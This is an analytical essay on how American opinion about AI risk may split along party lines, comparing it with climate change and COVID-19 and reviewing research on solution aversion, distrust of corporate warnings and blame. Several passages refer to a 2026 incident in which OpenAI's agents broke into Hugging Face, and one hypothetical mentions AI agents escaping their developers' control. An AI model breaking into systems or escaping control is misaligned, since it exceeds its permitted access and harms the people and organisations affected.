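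The evidence on AI so far consists of predictions and a few natural experiments. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes researchers who expect voters to adopt their leaders' views on AI, because the parties already disagree about regulation, unions and markets and will fit the technology into those arguments. Early in 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the government use them for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Yet The Washington Times (2026) reported that in May Anthropic ranked 15th for reputation among the country's 100 most visible brands, well ahead of OpenAI at 68th. Trump's order evidently did not ruin the company's reputation with the general public, though a national ranking is little evidence of how Republicans in particular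 see it.

Individuals can do much less about AI than they could about the virus, which could make opinion on AI either easier or harder to divide. Republicans and Democrats came to believe different things about the virus even though people who misjudged it risked their own lives. A person's opinion of AI has less effect on their own safety, so they have even less reason to resist their party's view. But masks and gatherings forced Americans to show their neighbors where they stood every day. AI offers few occasions like that, so the social pressure to agree with one's own side should be weaker.

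People were also paying less attention to AI than they had to COVID-19. Few voters ranked AI among their top issues before the Hugging Face breach, and although attention certainly rose in September, it probably didn't reach the level of March 2020. In Zaller's model, that keeps r low for many voters, and a quarrel among leaders that few people follow can't divide the public much. A much worse AI incident would change this, because more people would be paying attention when leaders chose their positions.

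Republican leaders also disagreed with each other about AI. Republicans in Congress rarely criticized the administration over COVID-19 in the tweets that Pew studied, but some openly disagreed with Trump's "hoax" posts about AI. Zaller's model gives an idea of how much such dissent might matter. In the earlier example, 14% of attentive Republicans were worried when all their leaders dismissed the danger. If a third of the messages they accepted had come from dissenters such as Josh Hawley and Thom Tillis, the share would have been 38%, and the party gap among attentive voters would have narrowed from 72 points to 48.

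## How climate change divided the parties, and what later disasters changed

In 1990, Democrats and Republicans worried about global warming almost equally. In March 2026, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*, 68% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans expected it to threaten their way of life. The gap took about two decades to grow this wide, and the fires, floods and heat waves since then have done little to narrow it.

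### From agreement to a 54-point gap

The parties did agree at first, but the public knew little about the issue. Few Americans had heard of the greenhouse effect before the very hot summer of 1988, and in 1992 more than a fifth told Gallup that they did not understand global warming at all. *A Cooling Climate for Change* (Guber 2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 that asked how much people worried about six environmental problems, including global warming, air pollution and contaminated drinking water. It combined the answers into a score from 0 to 18 and estimated the gap between a liberal Democrat and a conservative Republican of the same age, education, income, race and gender. The gap was 1.0 point in 1990, 2.1 in 2000 and 4.5 in 2010.

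The parties had moved apart on the environment generally, and in 2010 they differed more on global warming than on any other national problem in the survey, including health care, terrorism and illegal immigration.

Gallup has also asked for many years whether the effects of global warming have already begun. The table shows the share who said yes, with gaps calculated before rounding.

| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap | Source |
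|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 46% | 47% | −1 | Guber |
| 2001 | 60% | 49% | 11 | McCright and Dunlap |
| 2004 | 57% | 42% | 15 | McCright and Dunlap |
| 2006 | 70% | 45% | 25 | McCright and Dunlap |
| 2008 | 76% | 42% | 33 | McCright and Dunlap |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | 41 | McCright and Dunlap |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | 54 | Gallup |

The figures for 2001 to 2010 come from *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views* (2011). McCright and Dunlap adjusted for age, income, religion and other characteristics, and confirmed that the parties had diverged.

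Democrats moved more than Republicans on this question, although people often describe this history as Republicans turning against climate science. The Democratic share rose by 36 points between 1998 and 2026, while the Republican share fell by 19. Republicans moved more on the cause of warming. Between 2001 and 2026, the share who blamed human activity rose from 72% to 90% among Democrats and fell from 52% to 28% among Republicans, which widened the gap from 20 points to 62.

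The partisan gap is smaller on whether the planet is getting warmer than on whether the federal government should do more about climate change. The Muhlenberg College Institute of Public Opinion's *National Survey on Energy and the Environment Key Findings Report, Fall 2025* (2025) found that 94% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans saw solid evidence of rising temperatures, a gap of 42 points. The gap on federal action was 56 points in March 2026, and Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that it had not been below 51 points in the ten years Pew had asked the question.

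### Kyoto and cap-and-trade

Politicians divided over climate change before voters did. McCright and Dunlap date the split to the 1994 elections, which gave Republicans control of Congress. The new majority attacked mainstream climate research and promoted a few scientists who disputed it.

The Kyoto Protocol, agreed in December 1997, gave the two sides a specific policy to fight over. It would have required rich countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions. The Clinton administration supported it, but that summer senators of both parties had voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. After Kyoto, Republican politicians increasingly denied that the climate was changing or that people were responsible, according to *Understanding the Political and Psychological Roots of Climate Misinformation* (Stecuła, Cook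 and colleagues, 2025).

The effect on voters was much smaller at first. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the Kyoto debate. According to Guber's summary, average opinion hardly changed, but there was a hint of a partisan divide. The divide cannot have been large, because in 1998 Democrats and Republicans were still equally likely to say that warming had begun.

The next fight was over cap-and-trade, a policy that limits total emissions and lets companies buy and sell permits to emit. It had some Republican support. Senator John McCain sponsored a cap-and-trade bill in 2003 and still favored the policy as the Republican presidential nominee in 2008. In June 2009 the House passed a cap-and-trade bill by 219 votes to 212, with only eight Republicans in favor, and the Senate never voted on it. By the 2010 elections, skepticism about climate change had become a test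 of loyalty for Republican candidates. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who had called for a carbon tax, lost his primary that year.

Most of the Republican shift against climate science came too early for the 2009 bill to have caused it. In Gallup's annual March environment poll, the share of Republicans who thought warming had begun fell from 42% in 2008 to 32% in 2009, three months before the House vote, and by only another 3 points by 2010. If each poll included about 400 Republicans, chance could explain a change of up to about 7 points, so the first drop was probably real.

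The Senate had debated another cap-and-trade bill in June 2008, which may have contributed, but the same twelve months included the financial crisis and Barack Obama's election. Guber shows that worry about air and water pollution also fell between 2007 and 2010, which suggests that something unrelated to climate policy, such as the recession, caused some of the decline.

### Industry-funded doubt

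The best-known explanation for the divide is that companies paid for it. In *Merchants of Doubt*, the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway traced American climate skepticism to a few prominent physicists with strong anti-socialist views. Conservative think tanks then spread the physicists' message. Stecuła and colleagues cite an analysis that found 91 organizations in this movement had a combined income of just over $900 million a year in the early 2000s. Much of the money had ties to the fossil fuel industry, although the organizations also spent it on other causes.

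The sociologist Justin Farrell studied more than 40,000 texts that 164 such organizations produced between 1993 and 2013. Those with corporate funding were more likely to publish polarizing material. This is good evidence of a correlation, but it doesn't show that the money changed the messages, since companies may have chosen to fund groups that already agreed with them. It also doesn't show whether voters read any of the texts.

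Experiments show that misinformation can change people's minds about climate change. Stecuła and colleagues review studies in which a few misleading statistics made people less likely to accept that climate change is real, and in which misinformation canceled out a message about the scientific consensus. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula doubt that this happened often outside experiments. They argue in the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* that relatively little evidence shows that the industry's campaign reached the public directly.

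Comparisons between countries give the industry explanation more support. Belief in climate change tends to follow party in countries that depend heavily on fossil fuels, such as the United States, Australia and Brazil, and much less elsewhere. In Germany, the mainstream parties of left and right have accepted the science. But countries that depend on fossil fuels also have many workers and towns that would lose from climate policy, and their politicians might resist it without any industry campaign. Industry resistance also does not always divide voters. American chemical companies at first opposed limits on the substances that damage the ozone layer, but no comparable party divide followed.

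The timing also complicates the claim that the fossil fuel industry divided voters. McCright and Dunlap report that many fossil fuel companies stopped attacking climate science after Kyoto, with ExxonMobil the main exception, but the party gap among voters opened mostly after that. The think tanks continued their attacks, though, and their arguments may have reached voters through Republican politicians. In that case, the industry would have started the division and party leaders would have spread it.

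### Cues from party leaders

Jason Carmichael and Robert Brulle combined polls from 2001 to 2013 into one measure of public concern and compared changes in it with media coverage, statements by politicians, scientific publications and the weather. According to Stecuła and colleagues, research of this kind found that messages from politicians influenced concern more than scientific articles or people's own observations of the climate did.

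This method can show that opinion and political messages rose and fell together, but it can't easily show which came first, because politicians read polls and may talk about climate change more when voters care about it. Voters also discipline their leaders, as they did when they voted Inglis out. Many other things changed during those years, including the economy.

Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared two doubts that many American conservatives hold. Politicians argue much more about climate change than about evolution, and exposure to the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change but had no influence on their doubts about evolution. If conservatives simply distrusted science, following the news should make little difference to either doubt. Tesler also found evidence that political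 messages influenced doubts about climate change in differences over time, differences between countries and an experiment. Evolution is an imperfect comparison because people often learn their view of it in church as children, which leaves less for politicians to change.

McCright and Dunlap's data show a similar pattern. Over the decade, among people who said they understood global warming very well, 79% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans thought it had already begun, a gap of 42 points. Among people who claimed less understanding, the gap was 18 points. Zaller's model predicts this pattern. But respondents rated their own understanding, and a Republican who is sure that warming is a hoax may well claim a strong understanding of it.

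Conservative ideology probably explains why people were receptive to the messages, because nearly every remedy for climate change involves government. But ideology can't explain the timing by itself, since conservatives also disliked regulation in 1990, when they worried about global warming as much as anyone. The experiments that change only the proposed remedy test the ideological explanation more directly.

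### Did Democrats cause the backlash?

Republican voters may have been reacting to Democrats more than following their own party. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) combined nearly 200 polls to measure climate skepticism from 1986 to 2014 and analyzed news coverage from the same period by computer. Skepticism, including among Republicans, moved with the party cues in the news, especially those from Democrats. Their experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited online also supported the idea that people take cues from the party they oppose.

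The order of events fits this explanation. News coverage of climate change was heaviest after Al Gore's documentary *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006, and it mostly carried the views of Democrats, who consistently supported the science. Republican messages were rarer and more ambiguous until the Tea Party, a populist movement within the party, emerged in 2009. So a Republican who followed the news in 2007 would have learned that global warming was Gore's issue well before learning exactly where Republican leaders stood.

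The yearly Gallup figures suggest that any backlash was slow. The share of Republicans who thought warming had begun was 45% in March 2006, before the film, 46% a year later, and still 42% in March 2008, after Gore had won the Nobel Peace Prize. It fell sharply only in the year when Obama won the presidency. Perhaps a Democratic warning becomes more threatening once Democrats have the power to act on it. Merkley and Stecula's measures draw on many more polls, so they track short-term movements better than a single question asked once a year. But they cover at most 56 quarters, and other things were also changing over that period.

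Party cues have the best evidence of the three explanations, with support from time series, comparisons and experiments. It remains uncertain how much of the effect came from Democrats and how much from Republicans. Belief that warming had begun rose by 30 points among Democratic supporters between 1998 and 2008, so even if Gore did alienate Republicans, Democrats were not necessarily wrong to speak out.

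### Wildfires, heat and floods

After the parties had divided, disasters kept giving people reasons to worry about climate change. The best evidence on how voters responded comes from California. *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas* (Hazlett and Mildenberger, 2020) compared places that had recently been near a wildfire with places that had not, using votes on four climate-related ballot measures in three elections. These measures had real costs. One of them, in 2006, proposed spending $4 billion on clean energy, funded by a tax on the state's oil producers.

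Support for the measures was 5 to 6 percentage points higher among people living within 5 kilometers of a recent fire. The effect shrank with distance and was close to zero beyond 15 kilometers. Nearly all of the effect came from areas that vote Democratic, and there was almost no effect in strongly Republican areas, even close to the fire.

If fires raised support by at least 5 points in nearby Democratic areas and barely changed it in nearby Republican ones, they widened the gap in support between those areas by at least 5 points.

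The study used actual votes, which are more reliable than poll answers, but it had no data on how individuals voted, so some of the people who changed their minds in Democratic areas may have been Republicans. The statewide effect of any one fire was also small. If 5% of California's voters lived within 5 kilometers of a fire, a 6-point rise among them would add only 0.3 points to the state's total.

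Ordinary weather has even smaller effects. Patrick Egan and Megan Mullin matched national surveys with local temperatures and found that people became about 1 percentage point more likely to say there was solid evidence of global warming for roughly every 3 degrees Fahrenheit that the past week had been warmer than normal. A week 12 degrees warmer than normal would raise belief by about 4 points, compared with the 42-point party gap that Muhlenberg found on a similar question in 2025. The effect fades soon after the heat passes.

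Egan and Mullin's design is strong because people do not choose the week's weather. Many other studies instead asked people whether they had experienced unusual weather. *How will climate change shape climate opinion?* (Howe, Marlon and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 73 papers on weather and opinion. Of the 32 that used self-reported experience, 27 found a link between that experience and views on climate change. But people who already worry about the climate are more likely to notice or remember strange weather, so their views may affect the experiences they report, rather than the other way around.

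Results from measured weather were less consistent:

- The largest American study, with 348,500 survey responses between 1999 and 2017, found slightly more worry in states and years with higher average temperatures.
- Studies that tracked changes in opinion over several years generally found little or no effect of local temperature.
- A flood in Boulder, Colorado, and a drought in the Midwest had no detectable effect on opinion.
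- Most of the studies of British floods found an effect, but one did not.
- In New Jersey, people whose areas a hurricane had hit were more likely to support candidates who favored climate action.

Howe and colleagues found some support for a weak effect of weather on opinion about climate change, but warned that researchers had measured both in so many ways that their results were hard to compare.

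Concern about global warming sometimes rises in national polls after unusual weather. In 2012, 2016 and 2017, when most Americans said their winter had been unusually warm, Gallup found that the share who worried a great deal about global warming was at least 5 percentage points higher than a year before. But the 2017 poll came shortly after Trump took office, which probably alarmed many Democrats more than the mild winter did.

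Disasters seem to have had no more influence on governments. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Sam Rowan described research on whether governments around the world reformed climate policy after temperature shocks and natural disasters. It found no sign of reform at any level of government.

### Why the order of events matters

A disaster that comes before party leaders have taken sides can alarm both parties. The best example from climate change is the heat of 1988. That August, George H. W. Bush, then the Republican nominee for president, promised to counter the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect", and two years later voters of both parties were about equally worried. By the time of the California fires, voters had long known which party cared about climate change, and the fires moved voters on only one side.

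This lesson is plausible but rests on a loose comparison. Nobody has measured how similar disasters affected similar voters before and after the parties divided, and a national heat wave differs from a local fire in many ways. An early shock also doesn't permanently protect an issue from partisan division. The agreement after 1988 produced no binding limits on emissions, and it broke down once politicians began to argue about who would pay for them.

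The Hugging Face breach was an early shock in this sense, because members of both parties in Congress were still cooperating on AI when it happened. The next serious incident may come later in the process of polarization. By September 2026, the party gap on whether the risks of AI are very serious was 24 points, close to the 25-point gap in 2006 on whether global warming had begun. The gap on whether AI might destroy humanity was 10 points, closer to the climate gap of 2001. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, but it suggests that the parties were still much closer on AI than they are on climate change today.

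### How far AI resembles climate change

Strict rules on frontier AI would be expensive, as limits on emissions are, and would fall on a wealthy industry that can afford lobbyists and campaign donations. Most people can't check the evidence on AI risk or climate change for themselves. If Merkley and Stecula are right about backlash over climate change, AI regulation could provoke a similar one. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, so they will appear more often in news about AI regulation, and Republican voters may come to see it as a Democratic cause even if Republican leaders say little.

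The biggest difference between AI and climate change is in what industry leaders said. Oil companies helped fund efforts to cast doubt on the danger of their products, while the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned about the danger of theirs. Republicans who trust business more than government had a reason to take those warnings seriously. But some Republicans treated the warnings as a sales pitch, a suspicion that oil executives did not face when they denied that oil was harmful.

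Geography may also make AI risk less likely to divide the parties than climate change was. Coal and oil jobs are often in Republican states, which gave politicians there local reasons to resist climate policy. The leading AI laboratories are mostly in California, so their employees make up a smaller share of any Republican senator's electorate than coal and oil workers do, although data centers are spreading to more states.

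An AI incident can also be easier to connect to its cause. A fire near someone's home gives them a reason to support climate policy only if they already believe that warming makes fires worse, which is presumably part of why Republican areas in California did not respond. Nobody disputed that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. People could still disagree about whether the breach meant a worse incident was likely, but they did not have to accept contested science to count it as evidence.

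## When people reject a risk because they dislike the remedy

People usually hear about a danger together with a proposed remedy, and some who dislike the remedy come to doubt the danger. Psychologists call this solution aversion. It may explain part of Republican doubt about climate change, because the best-known remedies are taxes and regulation. The same could happen with AI, although people have a better reason for doubt when the companies giving the warnings might profit from the rules they propose.

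### From disliking the remedy to doubting the danger

Suppose the owner of a small business distrusts federal agencies and hears that the government must license powerful AI models because AI agents could escape their developers' control. If the danger is real, it is a strong argument for a new agency. The owner could accept the danger and look for another remedy, such as making AI companies pay for any damage. But that takes some knowledge of policy, and the owner would have to keep arguing with people who want the agency. It is easier to decide that the danger is exaggerated, because then no new agency is needed.

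In solution aversion, people's opinion of a remedy changes their view of the facts, usually without their noticing. They are supposed to work out how serious a problem is before deciding what to do about it. Troy Campbell, one of the psychologists who named the effect, said that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem."

Solution aversion is closely related to identity-protective reasoning, but the threat is different. The business owner might doubt the danger because the agency is unwelcome, even if no friend or relative had an opinion about AI. In practice the two are hard to separate, since people tend to dislike the same things as their friends.

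### Campbell and Kay's four studies

Campbell and Kay's *Solution Aversion* (2014) tested the idea in four studies, three about the environment and one about crime. One study was correlational and linked Republicans' skepticism about environmental science to the conflict between their values and the most widely discussed remedies. The other three were experiments with 120 to 188 participants each, according to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014).

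In the climate experiment, Democrats and Republicans read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, and then evaluated a policy to address the warming. Among Republicans, 22% believed temperatures would rise at least that much when the policy was a carbon tax or another form of regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market, for example through green technology. The type of policy made no difference to Democrats' beliefs, so the gap between the parties was about 33 points narrower with the free-market policy.

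Another experiment, on air pollution that harms people's lungs, also supported solution aversion. The last experiment looked for the effect among liberals. It told participants about violent home break-ins and proposed either looser or tighter gun laws. When the proposed remedy was looser gun laws, people who favored gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen. This suggests that solution aversion is not limited to conservatives.

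The 33-point difference is large but imprecise. If about 30 Republicans read each version, the 95% confidence interval runs from 10 to 56 points. The measure may also exaggerate how far people moved, because a Republican who went from expecting 3.3 degrees of warming to expecting 3.1 would count as having rejected the statement. Campbell and Kay wanted larger samples and more specific methods. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication.

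### The geoengineering experiment

A much larger test came from Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*, who recruited about 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. Their earlier draft, *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, sets out the design. Participants first read one of three invented news stories:

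- In the anti-pollution version, a scientific society called for stricter limits on carbon dioxide emissions.
- In the geoengineering version, the same society called for more investment in technology to counteract warming.
- The control version was about a town that made property developers pay for traffic lights.

All participants then read the same article, which was based on real research and reported that carbon dioxide would stay in the atmosphere longer than scientists had thought. They rated how valid the research was.

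People with opposing cultural values disagreed less after the geoengineering story than after the anti-pollution story, but about as much as after the control story about traffic lights. In the American sample, the anti-pollution story increased disagreement relative to the control. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an unwelcome remedy increases disagreement than that a welcome one reduces it.

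The narrowing also came from both sides. People with hierarchical and individualist values, who tend to dismiss environmental risks, rated the research 0.17 standard deviations higher than their counterparts in the anti-pollution group did. People with egalitarian and communitarian values, who tend to take such risks seriously, rated it 0.20 lower than theirs did. The average rating hardly changed. That result would disappoint someone who wants more people to accept a warning, but it might satisfy someone who mainly wants the two sides to judge evidence alike. The gap between the two sides' views of how dangerous climate change is did not differ significantly between the three groups.

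The stories also differed in more than the remedy. The anti-pollution story came with pictures of smokestacks and a "SAVE THE CLIMATE" banner, while the geoengineering story showed futuristic machines. Any of these differences could have affected the ratings.

Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, objected that the invented story used by Kahan and colleagues bore no relation to what mainstream scientists, or even advocates of geoengineering, think about it. The story presented geoengineering as more effective than stricter emission limits, whereas its real supporters mostly see it as an addition to them. An experiment with a false story can still show how people react to remedies, but its practical lesson is weaker because an honest scientist couldn't tell that story.

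### Newer evidence

Later research gives the idea only indirect support. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) asked people about their belief in climate change and their support for either cap-and-trade or a carbon tax that returned its revenue to the public. Belief accounted for about 40% of the otherwise unexplained variation in support among Republicans, compared with 15% among Democrats. This could be because Republicans who hate the policy talk themselves out of believing in the problem, or because Republicans who doubt the problem see no need for the policy. The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

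Republicans distinguish between remedies for the same danger. Bayes, Molden and Druckman (2025) found in *Republicans In the United States Show Greater Support for Climate-Change Adaptation* that Republicans support preparing for the effects of climate change more than limiting it.

The messenger may matter more than the wording. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* (2024) tested messages about solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, on 2,000 American voters. The messages came from different parties and presented the technology as an addition to cutting emissions, a substitute for cutting them, or an excuse for not cutting them. Whether voters shared the source's party influenced them more than any of these framings did. The experiment measured opinions of the remedy rather than belief in climate change, so it doesn't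 contradict Campbell and Kay. But it suggests that Republicans would find a market-friendly remedy much less appealing if they heard about it from a Democrat.

### When doubting a warning is reasonable

A person can also doubt a warning because the one who gives it stands to gain from the remedy. This requires no bias. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and that a company would warn about it 90% of the time if it were. Let f be the chance that the company would give the same warning even if there were no danger. By Bayes' rule, the person's belief after hearing the warning should be

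P(danger | warning) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × f)

where the last 0.9 is the person's initial probability that there is no danger.

| Chance of a warning if there is no danger (f) | Belief in the danger after the warning |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 10% |

If the company would rarely raise a false alarm, its warning raises belief in the risk from 10% to 50%. If it has a good commercial reason to raise one, so that f is 0.6, the same warning raises belief only to about 14%. A warning that the company would be equally likely to give whether or not the risk is real provides no evidence.

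This reasoning can produce the same pattern as solution aversion. A Republican in Campbell and Kay's experiment may have assumed that people who want regulation exaggerate warming, and therefore trusted the temperature statement less when it came with a regulatory remedy. A liberal may likewise have suspected that the gun lobby exaggerates crime. The experiments don't show how much of the effect came from disliking the remedy and how much from distrusting whoever would propose it.

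Even for someone who distrusts the company, a warning can reasonably lower the estimated risk below the original 10% only if f is above 0.9, meaning that they think the company is more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is. So someone who becomes less worried after a warning is probably doing more than discounting a biased source. Even a 14% chance of a disaster on the scale that the AI laboratories describe would justify expensive precautions. Distrust of the laboratories is a reason to want better evidence, but it doesn't show that the danger is a hoax.

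### What the laboratories stand to gain

David Sacks, who now chairs the president's council of science advisers, made the best-known case for distrusting the September warnings. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports his argument that the two companies are the frontier, so they can agree not to build superintelligence if they don't want anyone to build it. He said they should not ask the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", or to replace product liability with a process for approving new models.

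Sacks told Bloomberg that companies have a basic duty to make their products safe and that the labs seemed to be bargaining over it, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview. He also called the industry a duopoly of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Approval rules can protect the companies that already dominate a market. If getting a model approved cost $50 million, a leading laboratory could easily pay, but a startup that had raised $40 million could not afford to release a model. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, made this argument to Raw Story, saying that much of the alarm looked like giant companies trying to lock in their dominance. Rick Scott of Florida said that people who asked for regulation when he was governor had simply wanted less competition. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were creating demand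 for security products they would later sell.

Many critics on the left distrust the labs just as much. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and preparing to go public. He agreed with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thought Trump was foolish to reject regulation but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

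Both sides distrust the companies' motives. Cruz and Scott took this as a reason to doubt the alarm, while Noah took it as a reason to write stricter rules without the companies' help. In the Bayes example, two people who start at 10% and distrust the laboratories equally should end up equally worried. If the two sides aren't equally worried, something else must explain the difference, such as different starting beliefs or different readings of the Hugging Face breach. Solution aversion could also explain it, because progressives already favor regulating big companies and so have less reason to reject the risk.

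The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, disputes the suspicion that AI companies promote safety fears for their own benefit. He says that AI experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried, and that the heads of the AI labs were giving the same warnings before they had companies that could profit. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, by Grace and colleagues. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research prioritized more.

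Independent warnings of this kind can make up for a distrusted one. If the laboratories' warning raised someone's estimate of the probability of danger only from 10% to 14%, a second warning should raise it to about 60%, provided that it comes from a source that has no stake in the matter and would warn 90% of the time when the danger was real and 10% of the time when it was not. The survey does not quite meet that standard, because a researcher who sees a 10% chance of catastrophe is not saying that one is likely, and academics may also gain funding when people worry about AI. Still, it is hard to explain the researchers' answers as part of a plan to protect OpenAI from competition.

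The founders' early warnings are good evidence that they are sincere, but people can sincerely fear a danger and still prefer the remedy that suits their business. Yet if regulation would bankrupt the laboratories, as Trump claimed, they have no selfish reason to ask for it, and their warnings are more credible.

### Why the laboratories say they can't slow down alone

The laboratories reply to Sacks that a company that slows down alone mostly lets its rivals take the lead. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to a standard problem in game theory. The invented numbers below show how well one laboratory does, depending on whether it and its rival slow down.

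| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Laboratory races | 4 | 1 |

A laboratory gets 1 more by racing than by slowing down, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and get 1 each, although both would get 3 if they slowed down together. A law that reduced the payoff from racing by 2 would change this. Racing would then bring 2 against a slow rival and −1 against a fast one, while slowing down would still bring 3 and 0, so slowing down would be the better choice in both cases. The law would work even if the laboratories cared only about money.

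Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, put the point more dramatically: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Amodei (2026) adds in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that refusing to build the technology could leave it to authoritarian governments. This is also the laboratories' best reply to Scott, who said that people with families shouldn't build something that will kill them. If a rival would build an equally dangerous system a few months later, stopping alone would protect a researcher's family for only those few months.

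Sacks has a reasonable answer to part of this. Two companies that dominate a market and watch each other closely can often cooperate without a law, because if one cheats, the other can respond by speeding up again. But each would need to know what the other was doing, and Google, SpaceXAI and Chinese developers would have to cooperate too. American antitrust law also restricts agreements between competitors to hold back their products, which is why Amodei asked for an exemption covering safety talks. A narrow exemption under government supervision would address much of Sacks's worry about a cartel.

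The laboratories can also do more on their own than the simple game suggests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face breach forced the company to pause its model training. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily, along with principles for legislation. Steps that set a company back should make its warnings more believable, because a company that was only pretending to be afraid would have less reason to take them. However, a short pause sets a laboratory back only a little, and doesn't show that it could withstand staying behind its rivals for a year.

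### How each party may receive different remedies

The remedies for AI risk offend different people. The table combines positions that politicians have taken with objections inferred from the parties' usual priorities.

| Remedy | Likely Republican objection | Likely Democratic objection | Signs of support from both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing, or approval before release | Gives the government more power and protects dominant companies | Large laboratories may end up writing the rules | Hawley and Blumenthal proposed licensing in 2023 |
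| Pause in development | China may take the lead | China may take the lead; Democrats disagree about whether to stop entirely | 44% of Trump voters and 58% of Harris voters wanted a pause |
| Liability for damage | More lawsuits against businesses | Companies pay only after the harm is done | Sacks and Lina Khan both favor it, as does Hawley |
| Independent testing and audits | Could turn into an approval process | Too weak if companies choose their auditors | Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation bill; talks between Thune and Klobuchar |
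| Export controls | Cost American companies sales | Do little about accidents at home | Few so far, though the Trump administration used them briefly on Anthropic's models |

Licensing seems most likely to trigger solution aversion among Republicans, because it is the remedy most like the regulation in Campbell and Kay's experiment. But Hawley's proposal shows that not every Republican opposes licensing, and some may accept it if they see it as controlling powerful companies rather than protecting them.

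Liability has drawn support from unlikely allies. Sacks endorsed Khan's view that AI companies should answer in court for unsafe products, even though Khan led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden and was known for challenging big technology companies. Constantin reports that the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability from December 9, 2026, so victims of a defective product won't have to prove negligence. Liability may deter ordinary accidents well, but it would do much less to deter a catastrophe that left nobody to sue or caused more damage than the company could pay for.

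Independent testing is probably the easiest remedy for both parties to accept. Sacks thought the alarm was "becoming a panic," according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), but he called transparency and audit standards a good idea, provided the auditors are truly independent. The public also strongly supports independent safety standards.

Export controls might appeal to Republicans who worry most about China, since part of the burden falls on a foreign rival. But a voter can support them to win the AI race with China without believing that AI is dangerous, so agreement on export controls would be weak evidence of agreement on the risk.

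Democrats could develop solution aversion too. If they mostly hear AI risk cited as a reason to exempt AI labs from antitrust law or to override California's safety rules, some may decide that the risk is corporate hype, much as supporters of gun control played down break-ins.

So far, many voters seem able to dislike a remedy and still believe in the danger. In Politico's September poll, 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, while 44% wanted a pause. So at least 16% of Trump voters saw the risk without supporting a pause, and the same calculation gives at least 12% for Harris voters. But the poll can't show whether more Trump voters would have seen the risk if nobody had proposed a pause.

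An experiment could test whether distrust or solution aversion is the better explanation by adapting the design of *Controversy matters*, in which participants read a scientist's article about a danger such as flu or climate change. Some versions contained only the scientific information, some also proposed a law to warn the public, and some proposed a law mandating solutions. An AI version could keep the warning the same but vary the remedy and the source, which would be either a laboratory or a scientist with nothing to gain. If Republicans believed the laboratory less but the independent scientist equally under every remedy, distrust would be the better explanation. If they believed even the independent scientist less when the remedy was licensing, that would point to solution aversion.

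## Who is blamed for an incident, and which party gains the issue

Voters who agree that an AI incident was dangerous can still disagree about whose fault it was. People tend to blame the other party's officials, especially when they know little about who was in charge. By late September 2026, Democrats seem to have gained a modest advantage over Republicans in voters' trust to deal with AI. It is unclear how much that helped them in the November midterms, because voters were also turning against Republicans on many other issues.

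### Party labels and job titles

When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the city's mayor and Louisiana's governor were Democrats and the president was a Republican, so supporters of each party could find someone on the other side to blame. In *Assigning Blame*, Malhotra and Kuo (2006) surveyed 397 American adults online the following May and asked them to rank seven officials by how much blame each deserved for the deaths and property damage. Some respondents saw each official's party, some saw the job title, and others saw both.

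Party labels led people to blame officials of the opposite party. When people saw job titles, they made more principled judgments, based on each official's responsibilities. The experiment was small. If the researchers divided the sample evenly, at most about 130 people saw each version, and only around a third of those would have belonged to either party.

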